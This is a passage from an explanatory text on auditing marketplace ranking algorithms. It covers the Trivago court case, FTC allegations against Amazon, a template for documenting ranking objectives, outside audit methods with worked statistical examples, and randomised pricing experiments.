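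Trivago appealed, arguing that the court had to accept price as the most important factor because the software always chose the offer with the highest score and price had the largest effect on the score. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). The three appeal judges saw no good reason why a court could not draw conclusions about an algorithm from its results. They also thought the dispute mattered less than Trivago claimed, since Parkes himself accepted that the fee best explained the cases in which a more expensive offer won.

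Those cases matter most for consumer harm, and neither set of percentages isolates them. Importance percentages also depend heavily on the range of the data. An auditor who tests a shop's ranking in a category where every product pays 10% commission will find that commission has no importance, however large its weight in the formula. Bajanov's data also included offers that Trivago had filtered out before scoring, so his model may have attributed some losses to the fee's role in scoring when the minimum fee had caused them.

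An auditor who has the formula can measure the harm more directly with a paired counterfactual test. For each listing, the auditor sets all the click fees to the same amount, recalculates the scores, and compares the new winner's price with the old winner's. When X charges 203 in the example, the winner changes from X to Y and the price falls by 3. The sum of these differences estimates how much the payments cost consumers. It assumes that prices stay fixed, but booking sites might set different prices if they could no longer pay for position.

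### Whether a high fee signals a good offer

Besides disputing the percentages, Trivago argued that click fees carried information about an offer's quality. A booking site pays for every click but earns money only from bookings, so it can afford to bid more for an offer that visitors are likely to book once they see the details. If better offers produce more bookings per click, they will tend to have higher bids. The score would then account for quality even though none of its inputs described the room.

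Parkes tested this by searching the site himself in July and August 2019 for one-night stays in Adelaide, Melbourne, Perth and Sydney. He examined listings where the highlighted offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed, which gave 85 pairs of offers over three days. He compared the offers on free cancellation, bed size, free Wi-Fi, payment at the hotel and free breakfast. The two offers differed in some way other than price in 87% of pairs, and the statistically significant differences favoured the highlighted offer.

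The judge accepted that many offers for the same hotel differ in such ways, but rejected the conclusion about fees for several reasons.

- Neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid, so nothing in evidence connected the bids to the features.
- Parkes did not estimate what the features were worth. A traveller might gladly pay A$3 more for free cancellation but not A$40 more for Wi-Fi.
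- He compared the highlighted offer only with offers on the page. A filtered-out offer might have been both cheaper and better.

Trivago also called an economist, Mr Smith, who gave three reasons why a site might bid more: a better chance that a click becomes a booking, a larger profit on each booking, and the hope that the customer will return directly next time. Only the first has much to do with the quality of the offer. A site that makes a larger profit by charging more for the same room can also afford a higher fee, and steering consumers to such a site is the most harmful kind of steering. Smith had not examined the algorithm or checked real data to see whether higher fees came with better offers, and the judge gave his opinion on this point very little weight.

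The appeal judges agreed, and pointed out that in Parkes's own sample the highlighted offer was often worse than the cheaper one in at least one respect. They said only Trivago fully knew how the algorithm worked, yet the company had called no staff as witnesses and had not given even its own expert everything he needed to analyse it.

Trivago's argument could still be true of some other site. A company that wants to rely on it should compare offers for the same room and dates to see whether those with higher fees have better terms or fewer cancellations and complaints, and estimate whether the improvement is worth the extra price. Trivago did not provide this evidence, only a plausible theory and a small sample.

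### What travellers lost and what Trivago paid

For the penalty hearing, the two sides agreed on estimates covering December 2016 to September 2019. Published summaries have mixed up some of them.

| Amount in Australian dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 178 million | All click fees from the Australian site |
| 92 million | Click fees from highlighted offers that were not the cheapest |
| 53 to 58 million | The part of that 92 million that Trivago would not have earned if visitors had clicked the cheapest offers |
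| 37.0 million | Extra cost of the rooms people booked through those highlighted offers |
| About 30 million | The same extra cost after refunds for cancelled bookings |
| 44.7 million | Penalty |

The third row is a range because booking sites sometimes tied for the lowest price while paying different fees. The second and third rows leave out clicks in the site's map view.

In its announcement of the penalty, the ACCC says that Trivago received about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and that consumers overpaid by about A$38 million. In the judgment, those fees are A$92 million. The A$58 million is the upper estimate of how much they exceeded the fees on the cheapest offers. A different exchange rate could explain the small gap between A$38 million and the court's A$36,985,090, since the original figures were in euros, but the ACCC doesn't give one. The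 drop to A$30 million reflects refunds for cancelled bookings, which were 18.94% of the value of bookings made through Trivago, according to records of the travel group Expedia.

Trivago could not trace every click to a booking, but for the sites that reported their bookings to it, 2.96% of clicks led to one. Applying that rate to the 54 million clicks on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest gives about 1.6 million bookings, with an average overpayment of roughly A$23 before refunds. Most people who booked would hardly have noticed that amount, and few would have had reason to complain.

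The estimates compare only prices. Trivago had no data on the room type or extras in each pair of offers, so travellers may have spent some of the A$30 million on extras they wanted, such as breakfast or a flexible booking. The judge inferred that nearly all of it was a loss, because people would have clicked the cheapest offer if they had known that the highlighted one cost more. This inference is convincing where both offers were for identical rooms on identical terms, but less so otherwise. He also noted that consumers may have suffered other losses, which he did not try to estimate.

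The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, and Trivago proposed at most A$15 million. Trivago pointed out that it kept only 3.25% of its Australian revenue as profit, so its gain from the extra A$53 million in revenue would be about A$1.7 million. The judge considered the revenue figure relevant as well, because Trivago spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising that attracted more visitors. He set the penalty at A$44.7 million after a 10% reduction for Trivago's help in preparing the agreed facts. The court also barred Trivago for five years from presenting highlighted offers as the cheapest or best when they were not. The order restricts what Trivago tells consumers but does not prescribe a new scoring formula.

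### Allegations about advertising at Amazon

The documents in the Trivago case showed how a ranking worked but not how the company chose it. A pending US case concerns how Amazon chose its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states accuse Amazon of illegally maintaining monopolies, partly by alleging that it made its search results worse for shoppers without losing business. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and most of the documents behind them are not public.

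According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon staff called irrelevant advertisements "defects". The term also covered advertisements only marginally related to a search, according to Fortune (2023). The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told managers to "accept more defects" because the extra advertising was so profitable. One executive allegedly collected examples of the resulting advertisements, including one for buck urine at the top of a search for water bottles.

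The FTC also alleges that Amazon rejected a safeguard, quoting an internal position that search relevance and other "guardrails" should not constrain advertising. A guardrail metric is a measure of harm that must stay within a set limit while the company improves something else. Here, the measure might have been the share of advertisements unrelated to the search. Amazon then allegedly gave its advertising team control of a tool that could set how many places on the results page went to advertisements. A senior executive allegedly warned that this was like a fox guarding the henhouse.

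Several internal studies, as the FTC describes them, had measured the cost to shoppers.

- In 2018, Amazon's economists compared sponsored results with the ordinary results beside them and found that the sponsored products had a higher median price. For some share of displays, the sponsored product cost at least twice as much.
- The economists reportedly concluded that the growth in advertising was raising the average price of what Amazon sold, and that customers found cheaper products harder to reach as advertisements took up more of the page.
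- A business development team allegedly found that heavier advertising led to fewer purchases and more abandoned searches, but that advertising revenue far outweighed these losses in the short term.

Readers of the public version of the complaint cannot judge the size of the price effect because the percentages are blacked out. The 2018 comparison alone would not prove that shoppers overpaid, because a sponsored product may be both more expensive and better. The third study is the most relevant to an audit because, if the FTC's account is accurate, Amazon could see that shoppers were buying less and still have good reason, by its own measures, to show more advertisements.

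The FTC also alleges that Amazon used a filter, which would not appear in any scoring formula. Amazon's search page had a panel of expert recommendations taken from other websites. After Amazon bought the video-doorbell company Ring, Ring employees allegedly complained that the panel recommended rival doorbells. The head of search objected to favouring Amazon's products, but the FTC alleges that Amazon blocked particular competing products from the panel anyway. In categories where Amazon sold its own product, it allegedly displayed the panel only if that product was among the recommendations.

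Amazon disputes this account, and GeekWire published its response to the claim that its leaders told employees to accept more defective advertisements. In a later response to a different lawsuit, Amazon (2026) says that it has meaningfully improved the relevance of its advertisements, and that the share of advertisement clicks that led to a sale grew by 24% between 2021 and 2025. That would be some evidence of better matching, but it covers only people who clicked. It does not show how many irrelevant advertisements others had to scroll past, or whether the buyers could have found the same thing for less.

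The FTC chose its quotations to support its case, and the surrounding documents may change how the quotations read. A trial should bring out more of those documents. It is due to start on 29 March 2027, before a judge in Seattle without a jury (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*), but the date could still move. Amazon and the FTC have disputed whether to keep it, after a Californian judge called the January start of a related trial unrealistic (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

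The FTC and 22 states brought the second lawsuit on 31 August 2026. According to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*, they allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set ad prices. Amazon replies that advertisers were not harmed, because they adjust their bids to the results they get and the average inflation-adjusted price per click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. It adds that the FTC cites no evidence of higher consumer prices.

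If the allegations in this second case are true, the direct victims are advertisers. Shoppers would lose only if sellers passed on the cost. In its 2023 complaint, the FTC quotes an Amazon executive who thought sellers were likely to pass on advertising costs in general, but that is one person's prediction. To measure the effect, an auditor would need product prices before and after a change in advertising costs, and a comparison group of sellers whose advertising costs did not change.

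### A template for documenting an objective

Much of the work in the Trivago case went into reconstructing facts the company could have recorded as it built the ranking. The Amazon allegations suggest that it is also worth recording what staff knew and what managers refused to do. The template below is inferred from those gaps, and no court or regulator has prescribed it.

| Entry | What to record | The gap behind it |
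|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every quantity in the score, how the company calculates it, and where the data come from | Neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated its landing page score |
| Weights | The value of each weight, and how much each input varies in practice | The ACCC's expert began without some of Trivago's weights and had to estimate their effect |
| Filters | Every rule that removes an item or forces it in, with counts and prices of the items removed | Trivago's data did not mark which offers its filters had removed |
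| Proxies | What each measure stands for, and the evidence that it does | Trivago said fees indicated quality but had no data linking the two |
| Known harms | Internal findings and complaints, with the size of the loss and who bears it | Amazon's economists allegedly measured higher prices among sponsored results |
| Rejected safeguards | Each proposal, its expected costs and benefits, and the reason for refusing it | Amazon allegedly refused to let search relevance limit advertising |
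| Approver | The person who accepted the objective, and whether that person's team gains from it | The judge could not determine what part Trivago's senior managers had played |
| Version history | Dated changes to the code, weights, filters and page layout, with test results | Trivago's site changed so often that the court had to assess four periods separately |

Page layout belongs in the last entry because it can matter as much as the composite score, and a description of the score would not cover it. A Trivago employee wrote in an internal email that the size and colour of the prices had a significant effect on what users did. Trivago also displayed a higher price in red above many highlighted offers, sometimes for a better class of room, which made the highlighted offer look like a bargain.

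For the shop with two kettles, the completed record could fit on one page. The ranking multiplies the estimated chance of a purchase by the margin, with no filters. It uses purchases as a proxy for satisfaction, though 9% of people who buy kettle B end up with a broken kettle. The known harm is an average loss of 7.85 for each person who buys B instead of A and gets no other benefit from it. The shop might list, as a rejected safeguard, a proposal to exclude kettles that fail more than 5% of the time, which would have put A at the top instead of B and cut the margin per display from 0.72 to 0.40. The approver might be the head of sales. A reader could learn from this page what the shop decided and which buyers were harmed, without seeing any code.

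An auditor should also check the record against the running system. A practical way is to recalculate the order for a sample of past searches from the documented inputs, weights and filters, and count how often the result differs from what visitors saw. Frequent differences mean that some rule is missing from the document or that the document is out of date. The recalculation must use the data the system used at the time of each search. Trivago, for example, kept booking sites' prices for up to four hours before requesting new ones, so an auditor who compared the highlighted offer with current prices could mistake an old price for steering. Bekavac and Mayer could see some parts of X's code only as calls to another service, and an auditor could not recalculate those parts unless the company also supplied what those services returned.

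Honest entries on harms and rejected safeguards are the hardest to obtain. Managers who have read the quotations in the FTC's complaint may decide it is safest to write nothing down. A company can partly counter this by requiring an answer in every field, even if it is "none proposed", and the approver's signature. An auditor can then compare the answers with test reports and interview the engineers who worked on the ranking. Confidentiality is a more reasonable concern, since exact weights could help sellers game the system. The company can give the auditor the full record and publish a summary. A general notice of the main ranking factors, which some laws require, would be too vague to support a recalculation.

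### Model cards and Reward Reports

Two existing formats cover parts of the template. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained machine-learning models. A card describes the model's intended use, training and test data, performance for different groups of people, ethical concerns and limitations. It suits a single component, such as the model that predicts clicks. Trivago's steering came from how it combined components. It multiplied the click prediction by a fee and removed offers below a minimum payment, and an accurate card for the click predictor could have left out both steps.

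A Reward Report sets out what a system's designers want to optimise and why, how they turned that aim into a measurable reward, which other measures they watch, and how the system might fail. It also identifies the organisations responsible for the system and the people it affects. Thomas Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed these reports in 2022 for systems that learn by reinforcement, meaning that the software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. They intended each report to include a log of changes and a list of events that should prompt an update. One of their worked examples is a film recommender.

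A company that already writes Reward Reports would therefore have a place for most of the template's entries. It would need to add what it earns from each item, which items the filters remove, and which safeguards managers turned down. It would also need to list events other than model changes that prompt an update. At Trivago, booking sites paid the click fees and could change their bids without anyone at Trivago touching the code. A new commission schedule or a higher minimum fee can change what buyers see as much as a new model can, so either should prompt a new version of the record and a new calculation of what buyers pay.

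## Testing a live marketplace from outside

Few auditors get records like those in the Trivago case. Researchers, journalists and consumer groups usually have only black-box access. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), of the German research institute WIK, reviewed this kind of work in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*. They conclude that outsiders can do useful audits with restricted access, but that a platform's cooperation makes it much easier to establish what causes a pattern.

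### Four ways to collect evidence

| Method | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping: a program loads public pages and copies them | Prices, positions and labels for very many products | Personalised results, sales, and anything not on the page |
| Scripted accounts: programmed accounts imitate shoppers | How results change with location, browsing history or other traits | Much of how real people behave, especially over long periods |
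| Donated data: volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see | Real searches and choices, including personalised results | People who don't volunteer and, with desktop extensions, shopping on phones |
| Test purchases | The final price, the delivery and the product itself | How the ranking works, and faults too rare to turn up in a small sample |

Scraping provides the largest samples. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) used a data provider that ran about a million anonymous Amazon searches a day. Amazon would have blocked that many searches from logged-in accounts, so the results cover only what an anonymous visitor sees. Many sites forbid scraping in their terms of service. Some courts have sided with auditors, but the legal position remains uncertain. Some sites or outside companies supply the data through a programming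 interface, which takes less work than scraping, but the auditor has to check that the data match what shoppers see.

Scripted accounts give the auditor more control, because two accounts can differ in only one trait and search at the same moment. However, each account may need its own phone number, and an account that posts reviews can change what other people see.

Donated data come from real shoppers, but recruiting them is slow and many drop out. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States for *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. Of the 2,779 people who agreed to take part, 903 finished.

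Only a test purchase reveals what the buyer actually receives, which is why the European Commission used them in its case against Temu.

### Five patterns to test

Each pattern-based test starts from a null hypothesis, which describes how the data should look without steering. The auditor then measures how far the real data depart from it and considers what besides steering could explain the difference.

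| Comparison | Null hypothesis | Data | Statistic | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical offers at different prices | The operator's earnings have no bearing on which offer ranks first | Offers for the same product at the same moment, with delivery and fees | Share of pairs in which the better-paying offer leads, and its average extra price | Faster delivery, easier returns, a more reliable seller |
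| Close substitutes with different margins or owners | Products that appeal equally to buyers rank equally, whoever profits | Search results with prices, ratings, delivery times and brands | Average difference in position after adjusting for those features | Appeal that the data do not capture |
| Rank against independent quality ratings | At the same test score and price, better-paying products rank no higher | Laboratory scores matched to exact models | Difference in position between products with equal scores | Buyers care about features the laboratory ignored |
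| Rank against returns, recalls and safety failures | Prominent products fail no more often than their substitutes | Failures per unit sold, and positions before the failures came to light | Difference in failure rate between high and low positions | Prominent products attract less careful buyers and more scrutiny |
| The same query from different user profiles | Two profiles see results no more different than two identical accounts do | Simultaneous searches from accounts that differ in one trait | Overlap between the lists, and difference in average price | Local stock, live tests of the page, past purchases |

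Outsiders can't see an operator's margins, so they look for clues to what it earns, such as ownership, a "sponsored" label, a partner badge or a published commission rate. When two sellers offer the same product and the marketplace takes the same percentage from both, it earns more from the more expensive offer. A ranking that served buyers would usually put the cheaper offer first, so putting it first only half the time would be a bad sign.

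### A worked test with 200 pairs

Suppose an auditor finds 200 products that a marketplace offers from two sellers at the same total price, with one offer in each pair earning the marketplace more. If earnings had no influence on ranking and the offers were otherwise alike, the higher-earning offer would rank first in about 100 pairs. The auditor finds that it ranks first in 120.

By chance alone, this count would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected 100. The probability of a count of 120 or more would be about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the auditor also includes counts of 80 or fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 53% to 67%.

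This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the better-paying offers all came from ten sellers, how the marketplace rates one seller could determine the results of 20 pairs at once, and the evidence would be much weaker than it looks.

Even if the pairs are independent, the result rules out only chance as an explanation. Sellers who store goods in the marketplace's warehouses may both pay it more in fees and deliver faster. Suppose the auditor records delivery times and finds the following.

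| Delivery | Pairs | Better-paying offer first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paying offer is faster | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Same speed | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Better-paying offer is slower | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All pairs | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The faster offer leads in 75% of the pairs where speeds differ, whichever offer pays more. Where speeds are equal, the better-paying offer has no advantage. Delivery speed therefore accounts for the whole pattern, and buyers who want fast delivery may be getting it.

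If the better-paying offer had also led in 60% of the same-speed pairs, delivery speed could not have explained the result. But with only 80 such pairs, 60% is 48, and chance alone would produce 48 or more about 5% of the time. The auditor would need nearly 200 same-speed pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60%, so it is sensible to collect far more pairs than the first calculation requires.

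Some differences, such as how often a seller cancels orders, are harder to record than delivery speed. Even a small unseen advantage can matter. If it raised the better-paying offer's chance of ranking first from 50% to 54%, a count of 120 or more would occur about 5% of the time, and the original result would no longer be convincing.

### Evidence from identical offers

Travel sites suit this test because many agents sell the same room. *Vertical integration of platforms and product prominence* examines Kayak, a comparison site affiliated with Booking.com. For a given hotel, offers from affiliated agents appeared to be more visible than equally priced offers from other agents. The data came from a single city, according to Harpenau and colleagues, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

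On Amazon, several sellers may offer the same product, and the site picks one as the default. Jürgensmeier and Skiera tested whether a product became more visible in search results when Amazon itself was the default seller. They measured visibility across a very large set of searches in Germany, France and Britain, and adjusted for price, product quality, delivery, seller rating and sales rank. Amazon had a statistically significant advantage in only one of eight samples, where its offers were 4.9% more visible. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

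The adjustment for sales rank could also hide some favouritism, because sales partly reflect past positions.

Stockouts allow a cleaner comparison because the seller changes while the product stays the same. Chen and Tsai tested whether a product appears in fewer recommendations when Amazon runs out of it and another seller's offer takes its place. They also looked at stockouts among other sellers, which should not reduce recommendations if Amazon's involvement is the cause. Harpenau and colleagues consider this the closest to a causal test among the studies that only observe a marketplace.

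### Amazon's own brands

Amazon also sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. Comparing these with other brands is harder because the products differ. For Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, 184 US shoppers installed an extension that recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. The researchers then fitted this model to each product's position:

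position = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + effects of other features + a baseline for each search

The baseline limits the comparison to products in the same search. "Amazon brand" and "sponsored" equal 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, so α is the difference in position, measured in places, associated with being an Amazon brand. A negative α means a position nearer the top.

Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than rival products, but they were also cheaper and had more reviews. After the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, delivery, availability and match with the search terms, the advantage fell to 3.8 places. Sponsored products had an advantage of 6.6 places. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had almost none, so brand recognition alone does not seem to explain Amazon's lead. But the researchers could not see how often people clicked on or bought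 each product, and Amazon has those figures, which might justify the higher positions.

*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) uses a much larger sample with fewer details about each product. The sample has 8.2 million listings from 100 common searches, repeated weekly on 22 national Amazon sites between June 2023 and March 2024. Amazon's brands ranked 24 places higher than their price, ratings and a few other features predicted. This was one of the largest advantages of any brand, although some independent brands also did well.

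The timing of a later drop in the ranking advantage of Amazon's own brands is more revealing than the average advantage. In September 2023, the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones. About two months later, the advantage fell abruptly from 30 places to 20, while other major brands' positions did not change. A product's appeal normally changes slowly, so the sudden drop suggests that Amazon changed how it treated its brands. The cause is less certain, because the drop also occurred outside the EU and the FTC had sued Amazon that same September.

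Most of the change came from differences in which products appeared. When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, its rank fell by only about two places, so an auditor who tracked a fixed list of products would have missed roughly four-fifths of the effect.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera found the opposite for Amazon's brands. In their samples from France, Britain and Germany, Amazon Basics products were 46% to 49.5% less visible than close substitutes. The results may conflict because Jürgensmeier and Skiera measured visibility across the whole site, while Farronato and colleagues measured positions within the searches where a product appeared. A product can rank high in a few searches and be absent from many others, so an auditor should report both measures.

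Another approach uses sales to test whether a site places its own products too high. The null hypothesis is that products in the same position sell equally well. If the site favours its own products, they should sell less than others in the same positions. This reduces the need to measure everything that makes a product appealing, but outsiders rarely have sales figures and often have to estimate them from bestseller ranks.

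Farronato and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of hidden appeal, which prices and ratings do not capture, with a browser extension that removed some products from participants' screens. The remaining products moved up, which helped the researchers separate the effect of a product's position from its appeal. Amazon's brands again ranked about four places higher than similar products, but the gap shrank to about two once the researchers accounted for hidden appeal.

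They then used their model to estimate the effect of moving Amazon's brands down four places. Consumer surplus fell by 0.33%, because some buyers strongly prefer those brands and benefit from finding them quickly. A platform can therefore favour its own products without harming buyers. The estimate covers short-term effects in 19 categories, mostly everyday goods such as batteries and trash bags, and relies on an assumed average price sensitivity. One of the researchers joined Amazon after completing the work.

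### Hotels that charge less elsewhere

Booking sites have a different reason to distort a ranking, because a site like Booking.com earns nothing if a traveller finds a hotel there and then books more cheaply on the hotel's own website. In *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2018) tested whether booking sites ranked hotels lower when their prices were lower elsewhere. They collected more than two million listings each from Booking.com and Expedia, covering 250 destinations in 13 countries between July 2016 and January 2017.

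The researchers compared each hotel with itself over time, so lasting differences in location or quality could not explain the results. When Booking.com's price was 10% above the price on the hotel's own website, the hotel ranked about one place lower on Booking.com. On Expedia, the same gap was associated with a drop of 3.4 places. These differences are small given average positions of 108 on Booking.com and 134 on Expedia. Membership of Booking.com's Preferred Partner programme, which involves a higher commission, was associated with ranking about 75 places higher.

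The two sites also differed in how a hotel's position varied with its price on the site itself. An extra €100 was associated with a position about 5 places better on Booking.com and 12 places worse on Expedia. Hunold and colleagues suggest that Booking.com may have put more weight on its margin. Another possibility is that hotels raise prices on busy dates, when the ranking may change for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for local demand, but could measure it only roughly.

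A hotel's lower price elsewhere could affect its ranking in two ways. The site might check other prices and lower the hotel's ranking in response, which Booking.com promised European competition authorities in 2015 not to do. Or the site might favour hotels that people are likely to book there, which they are less likely to do if the hotel is cheaper elsewhere. Tests from outside cannot fully separate these explanations, but in both cases the hotel has less reason to offer travellers a discount.

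Causation might also run the other way, with hotels cutting prices elsewhere because their position is poor. If so, a hotel's position today would be linked to its later price gaps, but the researchers found no systematic pattern.

### Rank and independent quality ratings

Most of these studies rely on star ratings from the site being audited, which is risky because the operator can influence them. Amazon, for example, has a policy of striking through some reviews of products that it delivers, and Dash and colleagues tested how this affects shoppers' choices. The number of reviews, like sales, partly reflects where the site placed the product in the past.

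Laboratory scores from consumer organisations avoid this problem. The auditor matches each tested model to its exact listing, then compares positions with scores among products of similar price. If two products have the same score and price but the one that earns the operator more ranks higher, that would suggest steering. A weak link between score and position is not enough to establish it, since a ranking can be poor for many reasons.

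Small samples are the main difficulty. If a laboratory tests 20 kettles, the correlation between score and position has to reach about 0.45 to differ from zero at the 5% level. The auditor can combine product categories, as long as they compare each product only with others in its category. Scores can also reflect priorities that buyers do not share. For instance, a kettle might lose points for noise when most buyers care about price.

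### Products that fail or are unsafe

The self-preferencing studies that Harpenau and colleagues review compare products on features such as price, ratings, delivery and sales. As the review describes them, none links a product's position to its rate of returns, breakdowns or recalls. The review does not cover product safety as a separate subject, so such research may exist elsewhere.

The closest precedent in the review is a 2021 study by Juneja and Mitra, who examined how prominently Amazon displayed health products that promote misinformation. They chose search terms using Google Trends and the site's own search suggestions. A researcher and several paid workers labelled the products, and the researcher settled disagreements. An auditor could use the same design for unsafe goods, replacing the labels with recall notices and laboratory tests.

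Existing safety checks often don't show whether rankings promote unsafe products. The 2021 sweep reported by the OECD established that most of the banned or recalled products were still on sale, but not that rankings promoted them. A consumer group that buys only suspicious-looking chargers may find that most are dangerous, but it learns nothing about the typical charger on the first page. To test the ranking, the group would have to choose products at random from high and low positions.

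Test purchases can expose serious design faults with few samples, because every unit may share the fault, but they are an expensive way to compare failure rates. If kettle B fails 9% of the time, a group that buys 30 of them has about a 6% chance of seeing no failures. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 9% failure rate from kettle A's 3%, the group would need about 245 of each kettle, which would cost more than 20,000 in total.

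Shops and manufacturers already have much larger samples in their records. A study linking rank to failure would need:

- product and batch identifiers that match listings to warranty claims, returns and recall notices
- each product's position in a fixed set of searches, recorded before its failures became known
- the number of units sold, so that the researchers can calculate rates
- the reason for each return, and enough time for faults to appear
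- prices and the operator's earnings on each product

The number of units sold matters because popular products collect more complaints. Suppose one kettle model sells 10,000 units and 300 fail, while another sells 1,000 and 60 fail. The first has five times as many failures but half the failure rate. A public label such as "frequently returned" can help if the auditor knows how the shop calculates it. Customers often return clothes because they do not fit, so the auditor should compare products only within a category.

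Researchers could compare how often similarly priced products fail at high and low positions in the rankings. A higher failure rate near the top would be a harm worth fixing whatever its cause. To link it to steering, researchers would also need to find that failure-prone products rank higher when the operator earns more from them. Confirmed breakdowns and safety defects are better evidence than total returns, because hurried buyers may choose the first product they see and return it later even if it works.

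### The same search from different buyers

A site might also show expensive or failure-prone products mainly to certain people. To test this, an auditor runs the same search at the same moment from accounts that differ in one trait. The auditor also needs pairs of identical accounts, because results can vary even between those.

An auditor can compare two lists by dividing the number of products they share by the number of distinct products across both. If two identical accounts share eight of their top ten products, the result is 8/12, or 0.67. If two accounts with different purchase histories share seven, the result is 7/13, or 0.54. Only the gap between 0.67 and 0.54 could reflect the histories, and the auditor would need many repetitions to be confident that it does. Comparing average prices and failure rates then indicates whether one group gets worse offers.

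Farronato and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that Amazon personalised search results by demographic characteristics. This does not rule out personalisation based on a shopper's past behaviour.

Differences between real users are harder to interpret. If one person sees only expensive kettles, the system may be exploiting that person or responding to past purchases of expensive appliances. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, argue that observed recommendations alone cannot settle such questions. They write a recommendation as

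A(D, τ)

where A is the algorithm, D is the data used to train it and τ is the information about one user. An observational metric uses only the recommendations that the system actually made. A counterfactual metric measures how they would change if D or τ were different. The auditor decides which changes to allow, chooses an outcome such as the next recommendation, and calculates the metric from the outcomes under those changes.

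Akpinar and colleagues give two examples. The first, reachability, comes from earlier work by Dean and others:

reachability of item k = the highest probability of recommending k, over all allowed changes to the user's history

Suppose the auditor allows up to five changes to a shopper's ratings. If no allowed set of changes gives kettle A more than a 2% chance of appearing, the shopper has little practical power to get it recommended. Using the highest probability can overstate this power, because the best set of changes may be one that no real shopper would make. Averaging over plausible changes would avoid that.

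Their other metric, stability, measures the largest change in one user's recommendations when the data of a limited number of other users change. The auditor defines what counts as a large change. For a shop, it could be the difference in price or failure rate between the old recommendation and the new one. A system with poor stability may be easy to manipulate, for example by sellers who create fake customers.

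Both metrics require the auditor to submit altered data and see the result. On a live site, an outsider can roughly estimate reachability by changing the history of a scripted account. Measuring stability would normally require the operator's help, because an outsider cannot alter other customers' data or stop the recommender from updating during the test.

Neither metric changes what the operator earns, but it is simple to add earnings as a third input, m:

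A(D, τ, m)

Keeping D and τ fixed while changing m gives a paired counterfactual test. Outsiders can rarely set m, but sellers sometimes can. Hunold and colleagues describe a Booking.com feature that let hotels pay extra commission for a better position on chosen dates. An auditor working with a willing hotel could toss a coin to choose those dates, then compare the hotel's positions with and without the payment. The auditor could also record the prices and ratings of the hotels it displaced, which would indicate whether the payment led to travellers seeing worse options.

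## Randomised experiments with buyers

Products near the top of a page sell more, partly because people notice them and partly because sites put appealing products there. Suppose the kettle shop's logs show that 10% of visitors buy kettle A from first place and 6% buy kettle B from second place. An analyst can't tell from the logs how much of the gap comes from position. To find out, the shop can reverse the order for a randomly chosen half of its visitors. If 8% of them buy A from second place and 8% buy B from first, then being first adds two percentage points to the share of visitors who buy either kettle, and the other two points of the original gap come from a preference for A.

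Random assignment works because the two groups of visitors have, on average, the same tastes and budgets, including tastes that nobody recorded. Apart from chance, any difference in what they buy must come from what the shop changed. Randomising a product's position measures the effect of prominence, and randomising its price measures how strongly buyers react to price. Randomising the whole algorithm measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two versions, but doesn't show which ones were responsible.

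### Films on a television menu

*Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that randomised both the position and the price of films. The researchers worked with a telecommunications company that rents films to customers through their televisions. For six months, more than 600,000 households had a new menu called "Good Deals". The company split its 270 bestselling films at random into six sets of 45, one for each month. Each household saw 15 of the month's films in random order. A second random draw determined whether a household paid the usual prices or prices 25% lower on average.

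People in that country read from left to right, so the films on the left of the screen were the most prominent. The researchers estimated the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in rentals when the price rises by 1%.

| Type of subscription | First two places | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Standard | −0.69 | −0.76 |

Customers were less sensitive to price when a film was in one of the first two places, so a price rise there would lose the company fewer rentals than the same rise elsewhere. The difference came mainly from popular, recent and highly rated films, and prominence did not make people pay more for obscure or bad ones.

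The evidence is limited because the households rented only 2,238 films from the menu, about one for every 270 households. The estimated difference in elasticity between the first two places and the rest is 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.14. When the researchers counted three or more places as prominent, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It also faded after the first four months, perhaps because customers learned that a prominent film was not always a good one.

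### From measured demand to simulated losses

Zhang and colleagues put the measured elasticities into an economic model and simulated how customers would respond to different rankings. The company never ran a profit-maximising recommender in this experiment.

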